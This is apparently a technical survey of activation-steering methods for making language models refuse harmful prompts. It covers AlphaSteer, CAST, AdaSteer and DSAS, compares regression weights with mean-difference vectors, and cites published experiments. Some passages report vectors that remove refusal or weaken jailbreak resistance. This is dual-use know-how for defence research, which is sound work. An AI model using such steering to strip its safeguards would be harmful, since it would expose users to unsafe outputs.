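The steering vector is now a weighted sum of all the training targets, with a separate gate for each. In the three-coordinate example with α = 2, the prompt at (5, 2, 1) would receive 0.65 of its own target and 0.15 of the other prompt's. The unseen harmful prompt at (5, 0.5, 1) would receive 0.35 of the first target and −0.15 of the second. If the two targets were equal, each prompt's weights would add up to its earlier gate, 0.8 for the first prompt and 0.2 for the unseen one. When the targets differ, the third coordinate matters because it distinguishes the two training prompts.

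The objection about parameters is stronger here. If the targets vary in every coordinate, each row of the matrix has its own coefficients, giving about ten million free parameters per layer on Llama. But k gates are enough if the targets all lie in a k-dimensional space, so eleven target vectors, one for each refusal category that Joad and colleagues studied, would need at most eleven gates.

*Learning to Steer* (2025), which steers models that take images as well as text, predicts a separate steering vector for each input with a limited number of gates. It uses a small two-layer network. The first layer compresses an activation of 4,096 numbers to 100, which serve as the gates. The second layer contains a direction for each gate and builds the steering vector by adding the directions in the amounts the gates set. A function keeps each gate between −1 and 1, whereas w·h can grow without limit.

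Deep networks may develop such a limit without anyone imposing it. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) trained an eight-layer network to predict four measurements so closely correlated that they amounted to one. In the network's later layers, the features also collapsed to about one dimension. AlphaSteer's linear fit needs no training to reach this state because its closed-form solution already has rank one.

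Prompts can also have different targets without a second gate. If each target is a multiple tᵢr, the matrix still has rank one, and w comes from a ridge regression that predicts tᵢ instead of the constant 1. Each tᵢ could be the amount of steering the prompt needs before the model refuses, which AlphaSteer's targets don't include. AdaSteer already fits its steering strength to measurements of this kind.

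### Thresholds, fitted strengths and logistic gates

Several other methods also vary how much of a fixed vector they add, including AdaSteer, dynamically scaled activation steering (DSAS), and conditional activation steering (CAST), the threshold method of Lee and colleagues. They differ from AlphaSteer mainly in which data determine the amount and which values it can take.

| Method | Amount of the refusal vector added | What sets it |
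|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer | λ(w·h), with no limits | A target of 1 for every harmful prompt, after projection |
| CAST | λ or nothing | A threshold that best separates harmful from harmless prompts |
| AdaSteer | A straight-line function of the activation's position, within limits | The smallest strength that makes the model refuse |
| DSAS | λ times a number between 0 and 1 | A classifier trained on unwanted and neutral text |

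At an early layer, CAST computes the cosine similarity between the activation and a condition vector that represents a category of prompt. It compares this similarity with a threshold to decide whether to add the refusal vector at later layers. To build the condition vector, *PatchBench* used 1,500 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts and took the main direction in which the pairs differed. Cosine similarity ignores the length of an activation, so doubling h doubles AlphaSteer's gate but doesn't change CAST's decision.

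A search sets the condition layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold on which to steer. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a study of selective refusal that runs CAST from its official code, searched the first 15 layers, or the first half of shallower models. It kept the combination with the highest F1 score, which penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. The choice does not carry over between models. When *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* ran a similar search for toxic text, the best rule steered below a threshold of 0.049 on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and above 0.024 on the 7-billion-parameter version.

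CAST makes this check only while the model processes the prompt, so one decision covers the whole reply. Users can combine yes-or-no decisions. Lee and colleagues add several conditions to one model, each for a different category, and reverse the comparison to make a model refuse everything outside a chosen category. A single gate fitted to a mixed set of harmful prompts doesn't let users control refusal by category.

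*PatchBench* implements a version of AdaSteer that takes harmful prompts the model answers, steers each one with a range of strengths, and records the smallest strength that produces a refusal. It then fits a straight line that predicts this strength from the activation's position along the rejection direction. For example, if a prompt at position −2 needs a strength of 0.3 and one at −4 needs 0.5, the line gives 0.7 to a prompt at −6, which lies further on the answered side. Upper and lower limits on the strength prevent extreme values for unusual prompts.

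This fit has only a slope and an intercept, so a small sample can be enough to estimate them. The direction itself still has to come from averages. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao and colleagues identified the directions and fitted the coefficients on standard harmful prompts, using only a small development set of jailbreaks for adjustment. The slope should be negative, since prompts nearer the refused side need less steering. In *PatchBench*, it was negative for three models but positive for Mistral 7B.

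AdaSteer also fits a second coefficient on harmless prompts that the rejection vector makes the model refuse, to offset the push on such prompts. This coefficient depends on the activation's position along the harmfulness direction. As *PatchBench* writes the formulas, however, it multiplies the projection of the harmfulness direction onto the rejection direction. Both additions then lie along one line, so at any layer that receives both, AdaSteer adds a single number times a fixed vector, as AlphaSteer does. In AdaSteer, that number depends on two positions instead of one.

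DSAS trains a logistic regression at each layer to distinguish activations on unwanted text from activations on neutral text. Its output is

g = 1/(1 + e^−(θ·h + b))

where θ is a vector of coefficients and b an intercept. The method moves the activation a fraction g of the way to where ordinary steering would put it. For additive steering, this gives h′ = h + λgr, the same form as AlphaSteer with g in place of w·h. The researchers train the classifier on activations averaged over the tokens of a text, because they have no labels for which tokens are toxic, but apply it to each token separately during generation. The paper contrasts this "single interpretable scalar gate per token" with AlphaSteer's three estimation steps. By the rank-one result, AlphaSteer also has a single number that users can inspect at each layer. What remains harder to interpret is how the projection and the regression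 together produce w.

DSAS labels neutral examples 0 when training its classifier, whereas AlphaSteer uses them only to compute P. One variant of DSAS trains the gate and the steering together, with an objective that rewards moving unwanted activations towards wanted ones. With this objective alone, the gate went to nearly 1 for all inputs and the method became ordinary steering again, so the variant also needed a penalty for changing neutral activations. AlphaSteer avoids this outcome through its projection and the lack of an intercept.

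The two gates also fail differently when the activations carry no useful signal. A logistic classifier that cannot separate the groups outputs about 0.5 for every prompt, so DSAS steers harmful and harmless prompts alike at half strength. The DSAS paper confirms this by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the training activations. Steering at half strength would still induce some refusals, but it would also cause over-refusal. For AlphaSteer, if the projected harmful activations were pure noise around zero, w would point in an arbitrary direction and the gate would average zero on new prompts, so the defence would mostly disappear.

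## Predicting a refusal score and steering with the weights

AlphaSteer and the methods related to it use a fitted vector to set how much of r to add. A regression can also replace r. Take prompts with known refusal scores y, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, fit the prediction c + β·h by least squares, and steer with the weight vector β:

h′ = h + λβ

Moving h in the direction of β raises the predicted score as fast as possible, but the model may not refuse more often. Although the fit makes β·h a good predictor of refusal, the model may compute its decision from something else.

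### Least squares and Fisher's discriminant

Suppose the model refused n₁ prompts and answered n₂, and let r be the average activation of the refused prompts minus that of the answered ones. The ridge fit minimises

Σ(y − c − β·h)² + α‖β‖²

Unlike AlphaSteer's regression, this one needs the intercept c. The best intercept makes the prediction at the average activation h̄ equal to the average score ȳ, so it drops out once both averages have been subtracted. Setting the gradient with respect to β to zero gives

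(T + αI)β = Σ(y − ȳ)(h − h̄), where T = Σ(h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ

With labels of 0 and 1, the right-hand side simplifies to kr, where k = n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂). The matrix T splits into two parts: S, the scatter of the activations around their own group's average, and krrᵀ, which comes from the distance between the two averages. Since rrᵀβ is just r multiplied by the number r·β, that term can move to the right:

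(S + αI)β = k(1 − r·β)r

β = k(1 − r·β)(S + αI)⁻¹r

The factor k(1 − r·β) is a positive number because r·β, the gap between the two groups' average predictions, lies between 0 and 1. The factor therefore affects only the length of β. Without a penalty, the weights point along S⁻¹r, the inverse within-class covariance times the mean difference.

This is the direction of Fisher's linear discriminant, which maximises the squared distance between the projected group averages relative to the variance within the groups. Niyazi, Kammoun and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Vector Tuning and Asymptotic Analysis of Binary Linear Classifiers*, note that if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no classifier makes fewer errors than a suitable threshold on S⁻¹r·h.

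With a graded score, the weights are still (T + αI)⁻¹ times Σ(y − ȳ)(h − h̄), but the sum now contrasts high-scoring and low-scoring prompts, weighting each by how far its score is from the average. If equal numbers of prompts are scored 0, 5 and 10, the average is 5, so the prompts scored 5 have zero weight in the sum, although they still contribute to T.

### A two-coordinate example

Let the mean difference be r = (1, 0), and let both coordinates have a variance of 1 within each group and a correlation of 0.9. The second coordinate has the same average in both groups, so on its own it carries no information about refusal. Inverting the covariance gives

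S⁻¹r ∝ (1, −0.9)

which lies 42 degrees from r. The negative coefficient is useful for prediction because the two coordinates share most of their noise. When a prompt scores high on the first coordinate by chance, it usually scores high on the second too, and subtracting 0.9 times the second removes much of the accident. The gap between the groups stays at 1 while the variance falls from 1 to 0.19.

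A ridge penalty has the same effect as increasing every variance. The table shows the resulting direction and the share of prompts it misclassifies, assuming the two groups are normally distributed and equal in size, and the threshold is halfway between their averages.

| Added to each variance | Direction | Angle from r | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.9) | 42° | 13% |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 24° | 21% |
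| 9 | (1, −0.09) | 5° | 29% |
| No limit | (1, 0) | 0° | 31% |

As α grows, αI dominates S, and (S + αI)⁻¹r approaches r/α. The weights shrink towards zero as they turn towards the mean difference, so anyone who steers with them should first rescale them to a fixed length. Because S is a sum over prompts, the α needed to turn the weights by a given amount grows with the number of prompts. With 200 prompts, adding 9 to each variance requires α = 1,800, whereas α = 10 would add only 0.05 and leave the weights 41 degrees from r.

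With thousands of coordinates, the weights turn toward the mean difference r at different values of the penalty α in different directions. Along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue s, the weight is proportional to r's component divided by s + α. The weights are therefore approximately proportional to r's component where s is much smaller than α, and to r's component divided by s where s is much larger. A moderate penalty produces a vector that resembles r except in the directions where activations vary most.

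When there are fewer prompts than coordinates, S has no inverse, so some penalty is unavoidable. Chen and Tang (2021), in *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure*, recount a proof that Fisher's rule can do as badly as random guessing in this case, and that a rule that ignores correlations typically does better. They propose estimating the few largest variances separately and giving every other direction the same variance, which also lies between the full correction and none.

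The mean difference has sampling errors too. Chen and Tang also cite a result that errors in thousands of estimated averages can reduce a classifier to guessing even when the true covariance is known. But r needs only those averages, while β also needs the covariance.

Niyazi and colleagues move between the two directions in another way, by keeping the part of a classifier's weight vector that lies along r and multiplying the perpendicular part by a tuned number. For Fisher's weights, a value of 1 leaves the vector unchanged and 0 gives the mean difference. The tuned classifier did at least as well as either of these, with the largest gains where the covariance estimate was noisy. Like the error rates in the table, this result is about classification and doesn't show which vector would steer best.

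### Predicting activations from the label

Now reverse the regression, so that the label predicts the activation:

h ≈ a + yd

Each coordinate of h has its own one-predictor fit. For answered prompts, where y = 0, the prediction is a. For refused prompts it is a + d. These two predictions can be chosen independently, and the single point with the smallest total squared distance to a group of activations is the group's average. So a is the average for answered prompts, a + d is the average for refused ones, and

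d = r

The result holds exactly for any group sizes and correlations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proves it by computing the covariance between activation and label. A ridge penalty on d only shortens it, to kr/(k + α), because every coordinate has the same single predictor and shrinks by the same factor. With graded scores, the reverse regression gives the average change in activation per point of score. For equal numbers of prompts scored 0, 5 and 10, that is a tenth of the difference between the average activations at 10 and 0.

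The weight vector and the mean difference are both least-squares solutions, the first for predicting the label from the activation and the second for predicting the activation from the label. Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction for brain imaging in 2014, and researchers have since called the weights a filter and the reverse solution a pattern.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, put the two into one family, called continuum regression. For a direction v of length one, let R² be the squared correlation between v·h and the label, and V the variance of v·h over all prompts. The family maximises

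R² × V^γ

At γ = 0, only prediction counts, and the solution is the least-squares weight vector. At γ = 1, the solution is the mean difference r, because for balanced groups R² × V equals (v·r)²/4, which is largest when v points along r. As γ grows further, variance dominates and the solution approaches the first principal component. In the two-coordinate example, the mean difference predicts less well than the least-squares weights (R² of 0.20 versus 0.57), but activations vary far more along it (variance of 1.25 versus 0.24).

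### Why a good detector can be a poor steering vector

The argument against steering with the weights starts from the fact that their direction depends on variation in the data unrelated to the label. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) considers data made of a signal along one direction and this unrelated variation, called a distractor, along another. To recover the signal, the weights must be perpendicular to the distractor, which in two dimensions fixes the line they lie on. Rotating the distractor therefore rotates the weights, while rotating the signal changes only their length and sign.

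*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, gives a simpler example, in which one measurement equals the target minus some noise and another equals the noise alone. Their sum predicts the target perfectly, so both get a weight of 1, although the second is unrelated to the target. Similarly, when predicting refusal, a coordinate that varies with, say, prompt length could get a large weight because it cancels the effect of length on another coordinate.

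Such a coefficient does no harm in a detector, which takes the activation as input without changing it. Steering adds the weight vector to the activation, including the parts that cancel noise. In the two-coordinate example, raising the first coordinate by 1 along the weights also lowers the second by 0.9, although refused and answered prompts don't differ on the second coordinate. This step also goes against the correlation between the coordinates. With that correlation taken into account, it moves the activation 4.2 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for the same rise along r. Activations that far from normal are more likely to disrupt the text.

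Concluding that r steers better requires a further assumption about the model. Moving from an answered to a refused prompt must shift the activation along a fixed direction, and the later layers must respond to that shift and not to the noise-cancelling combination. If both hold, part of every step along the weights is wasted or causes side effects. We can't prove this assumption with algebra, and most of the evidence for it comes from image models.

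Pahde and colleagues trained image classifiers on data with inserted features: timestamps on skin photographs, extra brightness on X-rays of hands, and distinctive parts on synthetic birds. They made pairs of images with and without each feature, and used the change in activation within a pair as the true direction. Across all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the mean difference was closer to this direction than the weights of a linear classifier, although the weights separated the two sets better. Rescaling the coordinates before fitting brought the weights closer to the true direction, but the mean difference was still closer. This comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because the true direction is itself defined as a difference between activations. It also doesn't measure how well either direction steers a model.

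Fel and colleagues come closer to measuring how a network uses a direction. They trained classifiers to tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs where the background always matched the type of bird, and penalised them for relying on a chosen background direction. When they took that direction from the least-squares end of the continuum, accuracy on the worst-affected combination of bird and background was 61 to 63 per cent. Accuracy rose to a plateau for γ between 1 and 2, a range that includes the mean difference, and fell again towards the principal component. Here too, they intervened with a training penalty, not an added vector.

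*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026) supports the view that predicting a language model's behaviour is different from controlling it. Its method chooses which attention heads to steer by measuring how strongly each one mediates the behaviour. Across three models, on tasks that included refusal, this worked better than choosing heads with probes, which are classifiers fitted to activations. However, the comparison only covers where to steer, and doesn't establish which vector to add there.

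The weights can also isolate refusal better than the mean difference does, for instance when the two groups differ in topic. In the hypothetical 200 harmful prompts from earlier, violent crime made up 67 per cent of the refused group and 9 per cent of the complied group. Suppose one coordinate is the refusal label plus independent noise, and another is 1 for violent crime and 0 for specialised advice. The mean difference is then (1, 0.58), which is 30 degrees away from pure refusal. If the noise has a variance of 0.05, the weights point along (1, 0.16), only 9 degrees away, because topic varies widely within each group and the regression gives it less weight. If the noise has a variance of 0.5, the weights point along (1, 1.62) and contain more topic than refusal. The regression improves on the mean difference only when the refusal coordinate varies less within the groups than the topic coordinate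 does.

### When the two directions coincide

The weights point in the same direction as the mean difference r when r is an eigenvector of S, meaning that S only rescales it. Every r is an eigenvector when variance is equal in every direction and there is no correlation. Fel and colleagues state this as the only case in which the weights match the mean difference, which is right if they must match for every possible r, but not for a particular r. In the two-coordinate example, a mean difference of (1, 1) would give weights along (1, 1) despite the correlation of 0.9.

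Short of exact agreement, the spread of the variances limits the angle. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, note that the two directions stay strongly aligned when the eigenvalues of the penalised S don't differ too much. If q is the ratio of the largest to the smallest, a standard inequality puts the cosine of the angle at no less than

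2√q / (1 + q)

In the example, q is 19, which allows an angle of up to 64 degrees. Adding 9 to each variance lowers q to 1.2 and the limit to just over 5 degrees.

Without such a limit on q, the angle can approach 90 degrees. If the noise is concentrated along a line 30 degrees from the signal, then under a formula in Pahde and colleagues the weights are about 60 degrees from the signal and nearly perpendicular to the noise. The angle never reaches 90 degrees because rᵀ(S + αI)⁻¹r is always positive, so steering with the weights always moves the activation some distance in the direction of r.

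The scale of each coordinate also matters. Multiplying one coordinate by ten makes r's entry for it ten times larger and its unpenalised weight ten times smaller. Standardising the coordinates before fitting therefore changes the vector that ridge regression returns, and weights fitted to standardised activations need converting before being added to the original activations.

Multiplying a weight vector by the covariance of the data converts it back into a pattern. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses this conversion, which comes from Haufe and colleagues, to interpret a decoder of brain signals. In the two-coordinate example, the conversion turns (1, −0.9) into (0.19, 0), which points along r. For an unpenalised fit to two classes, it always returns the mean difference, so it is easier to subtract the class averages directly.

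### A guarantee for the mean difference

EleutherAI has proved that the mean difference is the safest choice when the model's readout of the concept is unknown. The proof assumes that this readout is linear, b·h plus a constant, and that it predicts the researcher's labels at least slightly better than a constant would. The result therefore still holds if the labels are noisy or if the model uses a concept that is only correlated with them.

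It follows that b·r must be positive. Otherwise the readout would on average be no higher for refused prompts than for answered ones, and for the usual loss functions a constant would predict at least as well. Conversely, any b with b·r > 0 qualifies once it is suitably scaled and shifted, whatever its component perpendicular to r. Only a steering vector along r raises every qualifying readout, because if the vector has a component perpendicular to r, some qualifying b has a large enough negative weight on that component that steering lowers the score.

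In the two-coordinate example, b = (1, 2) qualifies, since b·r = 1. Adding r raises this readout by 1, but adding the weights (1, −0.9) changes it by 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so steering with them would make refusal less likely.

The guarantee covers only the sign of the change, because a qualifying readout can respond to r by an arbitrarily small amount. Some of the readouts it protects against also hardly track the labels. In the example, adding (1, −0.9) pushes the readout the wrong way only if the second entry of b is more than 1.11 times the first. If the groups are normally distributed and equal in size, every such readout misclassifies at least 40 per cent of prompts. If the model's readout is known to be more accurate than that, both vectors push it the right way, and the choice between them depends on which pushes harder. EleutherAI point out that if b is known, the best vector of a given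 length is b scaled to that length.

### Labels that record the model's own behaviour

That last point favours the weights when the label records whether the model refused. The argument from filters and patterns relies on the label shaping the activation, which is reasonable for a label such as "harmful". But the model computes the activation h before it refuses or complies, so a refusal label is a result of the activation.

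Suppose the model refuses whenever b·h exceeds some threshold, and that activations over all prompts follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ. Any part of h that is uncorrelated with b·h is then independent of the decision and has the same average in both groups. The averages can differ only along Σb, the direction in which activations vary together with b·h. So r is proportional to Σb, and the least-squares weights are proportional to

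Σ⁻¹Σb = b

The regression recovered the readout, which is the best vector to add, while the covariance turned the mean difference away from the readout's direction.

With unit variances, a correlation of 0.9 and b = (1, −0.9), the mean difference points along (1, 0) and the weights along (1, −0.9). These directions are the same as in the earlier example, where the second coordinate only cancelled noise, but a step of length one now raises b·h by 1.35 along the weights and by 1 along the mean difference. Which vector steers better therefore depends on how later layers use the activation, which the averages and the covariance don't determine.

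The contrast between refused and answered prompts that AlphaSteer uses for r is of this kind. Real models depart from the idealised case because their later layers don't apply one linear threshold, and harmful prompts from several datasets are unlikely to follow a single normal distribution. Recovering b also requires a good estimate of Σ. A few hundred prompts can't provide one without a strong penalty, which turns the weights back towards r.

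### Reading with one vector and writing with another

A method can use different vectors for detection and steering. AlphaSteer's gate vector w, derived earlier, is proportional to (C + αI)⁻¹x̄, where x̄ is the average projected harmful activation and C is the scatter around it. This has the same form as the ridge weights (S + αI)⁻¹r. The projection sends the average benign activation to about zero, so x̄ is approximately the difference between the mean projected harmful and benign activations. Only the harmful prompts contribute to C.

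AlphaSteer adds r rather than w, so any noise-cancelling coefficients in w can change how much steering a prompt receives but cannot change the direction of that steering. Fel and colleagues describe the same division in sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features. The encoder acts as a filter that measures how strongly a feature is present, and the decoder acts as a pattern that writes the feature back into the activation.

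## How regression weights and mean differences compare in steering tests

Only experiments that test both vectors on the same model can show whether regression weights or a mean difference steers better. Most of these experiments take their weights from logistic regression instead of least squares. In large samples, the two methods give weights that point in the same direction if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance. With a few hundred examples and thousands of coordinates, however, many weight vectors separate the training groups perfectly, and the training settings determine which one the fit produces.

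The number of training steps is one such setting. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, point out that the first step from zero weights goes close to the direction of the mean difference. A classifier with zero weights gives every example a probability of 0.5, so for two groups of equal size the step is proportional to

Σ(y − ½)h = (n/4)r

where n is the total number of examples. Later steps can turn the weights away from r. Stopping early therefore works much like a large ridge penalty, and an experiment that compares "probe weights" with a mean difference may be comparing two very similar vectors or two very different ones.

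Each vector also needs a suitable strength λ, because a worse direction can outperform a better one if its λ is better chosen.

### Refusal as a multiple-choice answer

Im and Li compared several kinds of steering vector on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Their data covers seven behaviours, including refusal, and each question has two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. To compute the vectors, they recorded activations for each question twice, once with each answer letter appended. They trained the classifier for 1,000 steps and applied every vector at layer 13.

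On refusal, the model gave the target answer an average probability of 87.5 per cent with the mean difference and 79.2 per cent with the classifier weights. It chose that answer 90 per cent of the time with the mean difference and 80 per cent with the weights. All the published accuracies are even numbers, which is consistent with 50 test questions per behaviour. If so, the ten-point gap on refusal comes from five questions. The mean difference also did better on the six other behaviours. Its lead in average probability ranged from 6 points for corrigibility (accepting correction by humans) to 27 for coordinating with other AI systems.

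Im and Li tuned each vector the same way, choosing a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 on separate validation questions. But the vectors had different lengths before multiplication. The mean difference kept its natural length, while Im and Li rescaled the weights so that their length equaled the standard deviation of the activations along their direction. In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, with groups of equal size, the rescaled weights would have length 0.49 and the mean difference r would have length 1. At the largest multiplier, the weights would therefore move activations only about half as far as r.

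If the weight vector was too short, that probably doesn't explain the whole result. The comparison includes two vectors made from principal components, both rescaled to length one, and their average probabilities are within half a point of each other on every behaviour, most likely because neither moved the model much. The unsteered probability of the refusal answer would then be near 65 per cent, which would mean that the weights did induce refusal, though less than the mean difference did. For coordination and survival instinct, however, the weights scored roughly 5 and 12 points below the principal components. A vector that was only too short would leave the probability almost unchanged, so these drops suggest that the weights pushed the model the wrong way, as can happen when they contain coefficients that cancel noise.

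Im and Li also prove that adding the mean difference to the activations of negative examples brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. This is the reverse regression from the previous section, applied to pairs. The result is about distances between activations, so it can't show which vector changes the model's answers more.

Steering a model to choose a letter that stands for refusal is also easier than steering it to decline a harmful request in free text. The activations come from the answer letter, after the model has read both options, whereas a defence against jailbreaks has to act before the reply begins.

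### Written replies to harmless and harmful requests

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, measured written replies from four chat models. Their vectors reduce over-refusal by making models answer harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The evaluation therefore doesn't show which vector induces more refusal, but it does measure how each one affects refusal of harmful requests.

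Every vector came from 256 training examples. In the main version of the experiment, the desired examples included refusals of harmful requests, so that the vectors wouldn't weaken the model's refusal of such requests. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with the mean difference first and the probe weights second. The safety score depends on how often Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, flags the replies.

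| Model | Harmless-sounding requests answered | Safety score, harmful requests | Safety score, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +8 / +10 | −4 / −10 | −28 / −30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +10 / +10 | −2 / −3 | −16 / −14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +32 / +29 | −8 / −8 | −15 / −8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +18 / +11 | +4 / +4 | −16 / −12 |

Neither vector is consistently better. On the larger Llama model, the regression weights reduced ordinary safety by 10 points, compared with 4 for the mean difference. On the smaller Llama model, the weights reduced safety under jailbreaks less than the mean difference did. Both vectors made every model more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

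The largest gap between the regression weights and the mean difference appeared on a second set of harmless-sounding requests, taken from a different benchmark. On the larger Llama model, steering with the weights raised the share of these requests that were answered by 32 points, compared with 15 for the mean difference. When Goyal and Daumé left refusals of harmful requests out of the training data, the gains were 12 points for the weights and 14 for the mean difference. The advantage of the weights thus depended on including these refusals in the positive examples. When they are included, both the positive and negative examples contain refusals, and the label records whether a reply was appropriate instead of whether the model refused.

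Goyal and Daumé tuned the strength, layer and token position separately for each method. They looked for the settings that gave the largest difference between the share of harmless-sounding requests answered and the share of harmful ones answered, and did not use jailbreaks in the tuning. For the four models in the order of the table, the chosen strengths were 1, 2, 4 and 5 for the mean difference and 3, 0.5, 1 and 4 for the regression weights. The stated search range ends at 4, so three of these eight values are at or above that limit, and a wider search might have changed the ranking.

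The same evaluation includes vectors trained by gradient descent through the whole model. ReFT-r1, which is trained for both detection and steering, performed about as well as the mean difference and the probe weights. A vector trained only to make the desired replies more probable was less stable. It cut Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 62 to 33 per cent when its training data included refusals of harmful requests, but by only 3 points when the data left them out.

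### Correcting the mean difference with a covariance

Regression weights are proportional to the mean difference multiplied by an inverse covariance, so a researcher can apply the correction without fitting a regression. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, do this with an estimator they call the ridge mean difference. With r taken from refused and answered prompts, and Σ_N the covariance of the activations on the answered ones, the vector is

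v = (Σ_N + αI)⁻¹r

rescaled to length one. They set α to 0.01. A covariance is an average over prompts, whereas the scatter matrix S in the previous section is a sum, so with their 3,712 answered prompts this corresponds to a penalty of about 37 on the sum.

The ridge mean difference uses only the spread of the answered prompts, while Fisher's discriminant uses the spread of both groups. Suppose that the mean difference is r = (1, 1) and that the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 0.25 on answered prompts and 1 and 4 on refused ones. With a negligible penalty, the ridge mean difference points along (1, 4). Fisher's direction for groups of equal size uses the average variances, 1 and 2.125, and points along (1, 0.47). The ridge mean difference therefore puts most of its weight on the second coordinate, which regression would give less weight because the refused prompts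 vary widely there. AlphaSteer's gate vector instead uses the spread of harmful prompts alone.

A second version weights each prompt by a graded refusal score. To compute it, García-Ferrero and colleagues sample five answers to the prompt, have another language model judge whether each is a refusal, and combine the judgements into a number between −1 and 1, giving more probable answers more weight. The judge also counts government-aligned talking points as refusals, which matters because the models they study often avoid political questions without saying anything like "I'm sorry".

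The weighted version also subtracts a neutral offset, the average activation on prompts with scores near zero, before taking the means. This offset cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other, so it cannot change the mean difference, although García-Ferrero and colleagues credit it with helping the vector generalise. The covariance formula as printed subtracts the offset from the mean but not from the activations, which would add a term that turns the vector away from the neutral average. If the offset is subtracted from both, it has no effect on the vector, and the two versions differ only in how they weight prompts.

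To induce refusal, García-Ferrero and colleagues used the weighted vector to steer Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model, and tested it on questions about world politics. The model refused 25 per cent of these without steering. Steering raised this to nearly 50 per cent with little effect on 100 general prompts, and to 72 per cent with a modest rise in refusals of general prompts. When steering was strong enough to bring refusal of political questions close to 100 per cent, the model also refused most general prompts. The covariance correction therefore didn't prevent the over-refusal that adding any fixed vector causes, and they suggest a gate such as the one in conditional activation steering.

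This experiment did not include a plain mean difference for comparison, and it targeted political questions instead of harmful requests. The paper compares its estimators only on removing political refusals. In that comparison, the same automatic search set the steering strength for each estimator, and no estimator was best on both training sets.

Pham and colleagues compared the mean difference with Fisher's direction in a test of removing refusal and found the mean difference stronger overall. They suggested that estimating a covariance takes many more samples, and the algebra supports that explanation. They computed each vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, with a penalty of 0.0001. With 256 prompts and several thousand coordinates, the activations don't vary within either group along most directions. Because the penalty is tiny, the resulting vector lies almost entirely along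 those directions and includes any sampling error in r along them.

### Directions from repeated classifiers

Repeated regression can give several weight vectors instead of one. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) fits a linear classifier to two groups of activations, removes the component along the classifier's weights from the training data, and fits another classifier to what remains. After several rounds, the weight vectors span a subspace in which the groups differ.

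INLP finds further directions because deleting the weights usually leaves part of the mean difference behind. In the two-coordinate example, after INLP deletes the first classifier's direction, (1, −0.9), the averages still differ along (0.9, 1), and a second classifier misclassifies 40 per cent of prompts, which is better than chance. If the first round deleted the mean difference, r, instead, the two averages would coincide and no linear classifier could do better than guessing. A long list of INLP directions is therefore weak evidence that refusal has many dimensions, since some of them may exist only because earlier classifiers did not point along r.

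Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, compare INLP with the mean difference between harmful and harmless activations on five open chat models. They mainly test how well each method removes refusal, and the better of two INLP interventions was competitive with the mean difference. Their geometric finding is also relevant to inducing refusal. Deleting the INLP directions from an activation puts it between the harmful and harmless clusters, while reflecting it across the classifiers' boundaries moves it into the opposite cluster. They take this as a sign that models represent the absence of a concept differently from its opposite.

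If the model has missed a prompt's harmful purpose, cancelling the features that make the prompt look harmless would therefore not be enough to move its activation into the harmful cluster. A reflection also moves each activation by twice its distance from the boundary, whereas adding λr moves every activation by the same amount. But reflection would be useful only for activations on the harmless side, so a defence that used it would need to determine reliably which side a prompt is on.

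### Detection and steering on other concepts

In the largest comparison, *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested vectors for concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge rather than refusal, with 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. They credit the mean-difference vector to Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who had found in an earlier study of true and false statements that it influenced a model's output more than the weights of other probes did.

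The vectors for each concept came from 144 examples, half of which contained the concept. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

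| Vector | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Main component of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The mean difference and the probe weights detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference steers more than twice as well and has the higher steering score at all four layers. Both principal-component vectors are much worse than the probe weights at detection but slightly better at steering. Detection scores are therefore almost no help in choosing between the probe weights and the mean difference for steering.

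All these steering scores are low, well below the 0.894 scored by describing the concept in a prompt. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the mean difference here but had no such lead in the over-refusal tests, so rankings on concepts like bridges may not carry over to refusal.

Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each method and concept, chose the best on five instructions, and scored it on five others. Here, too, equal tuning may have favoured the mean difference. They rescaled both vectors to length one, then multiplied each strength by the largest activation found in the detection data. If they measured that activation along each method's own vector, they probably added shorter vectors when steering with the regression weights, because activations tend to spread less in that direction, as in the two-coordinate example. This would matter only for concepts whose best strength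 lay outside the range tested.

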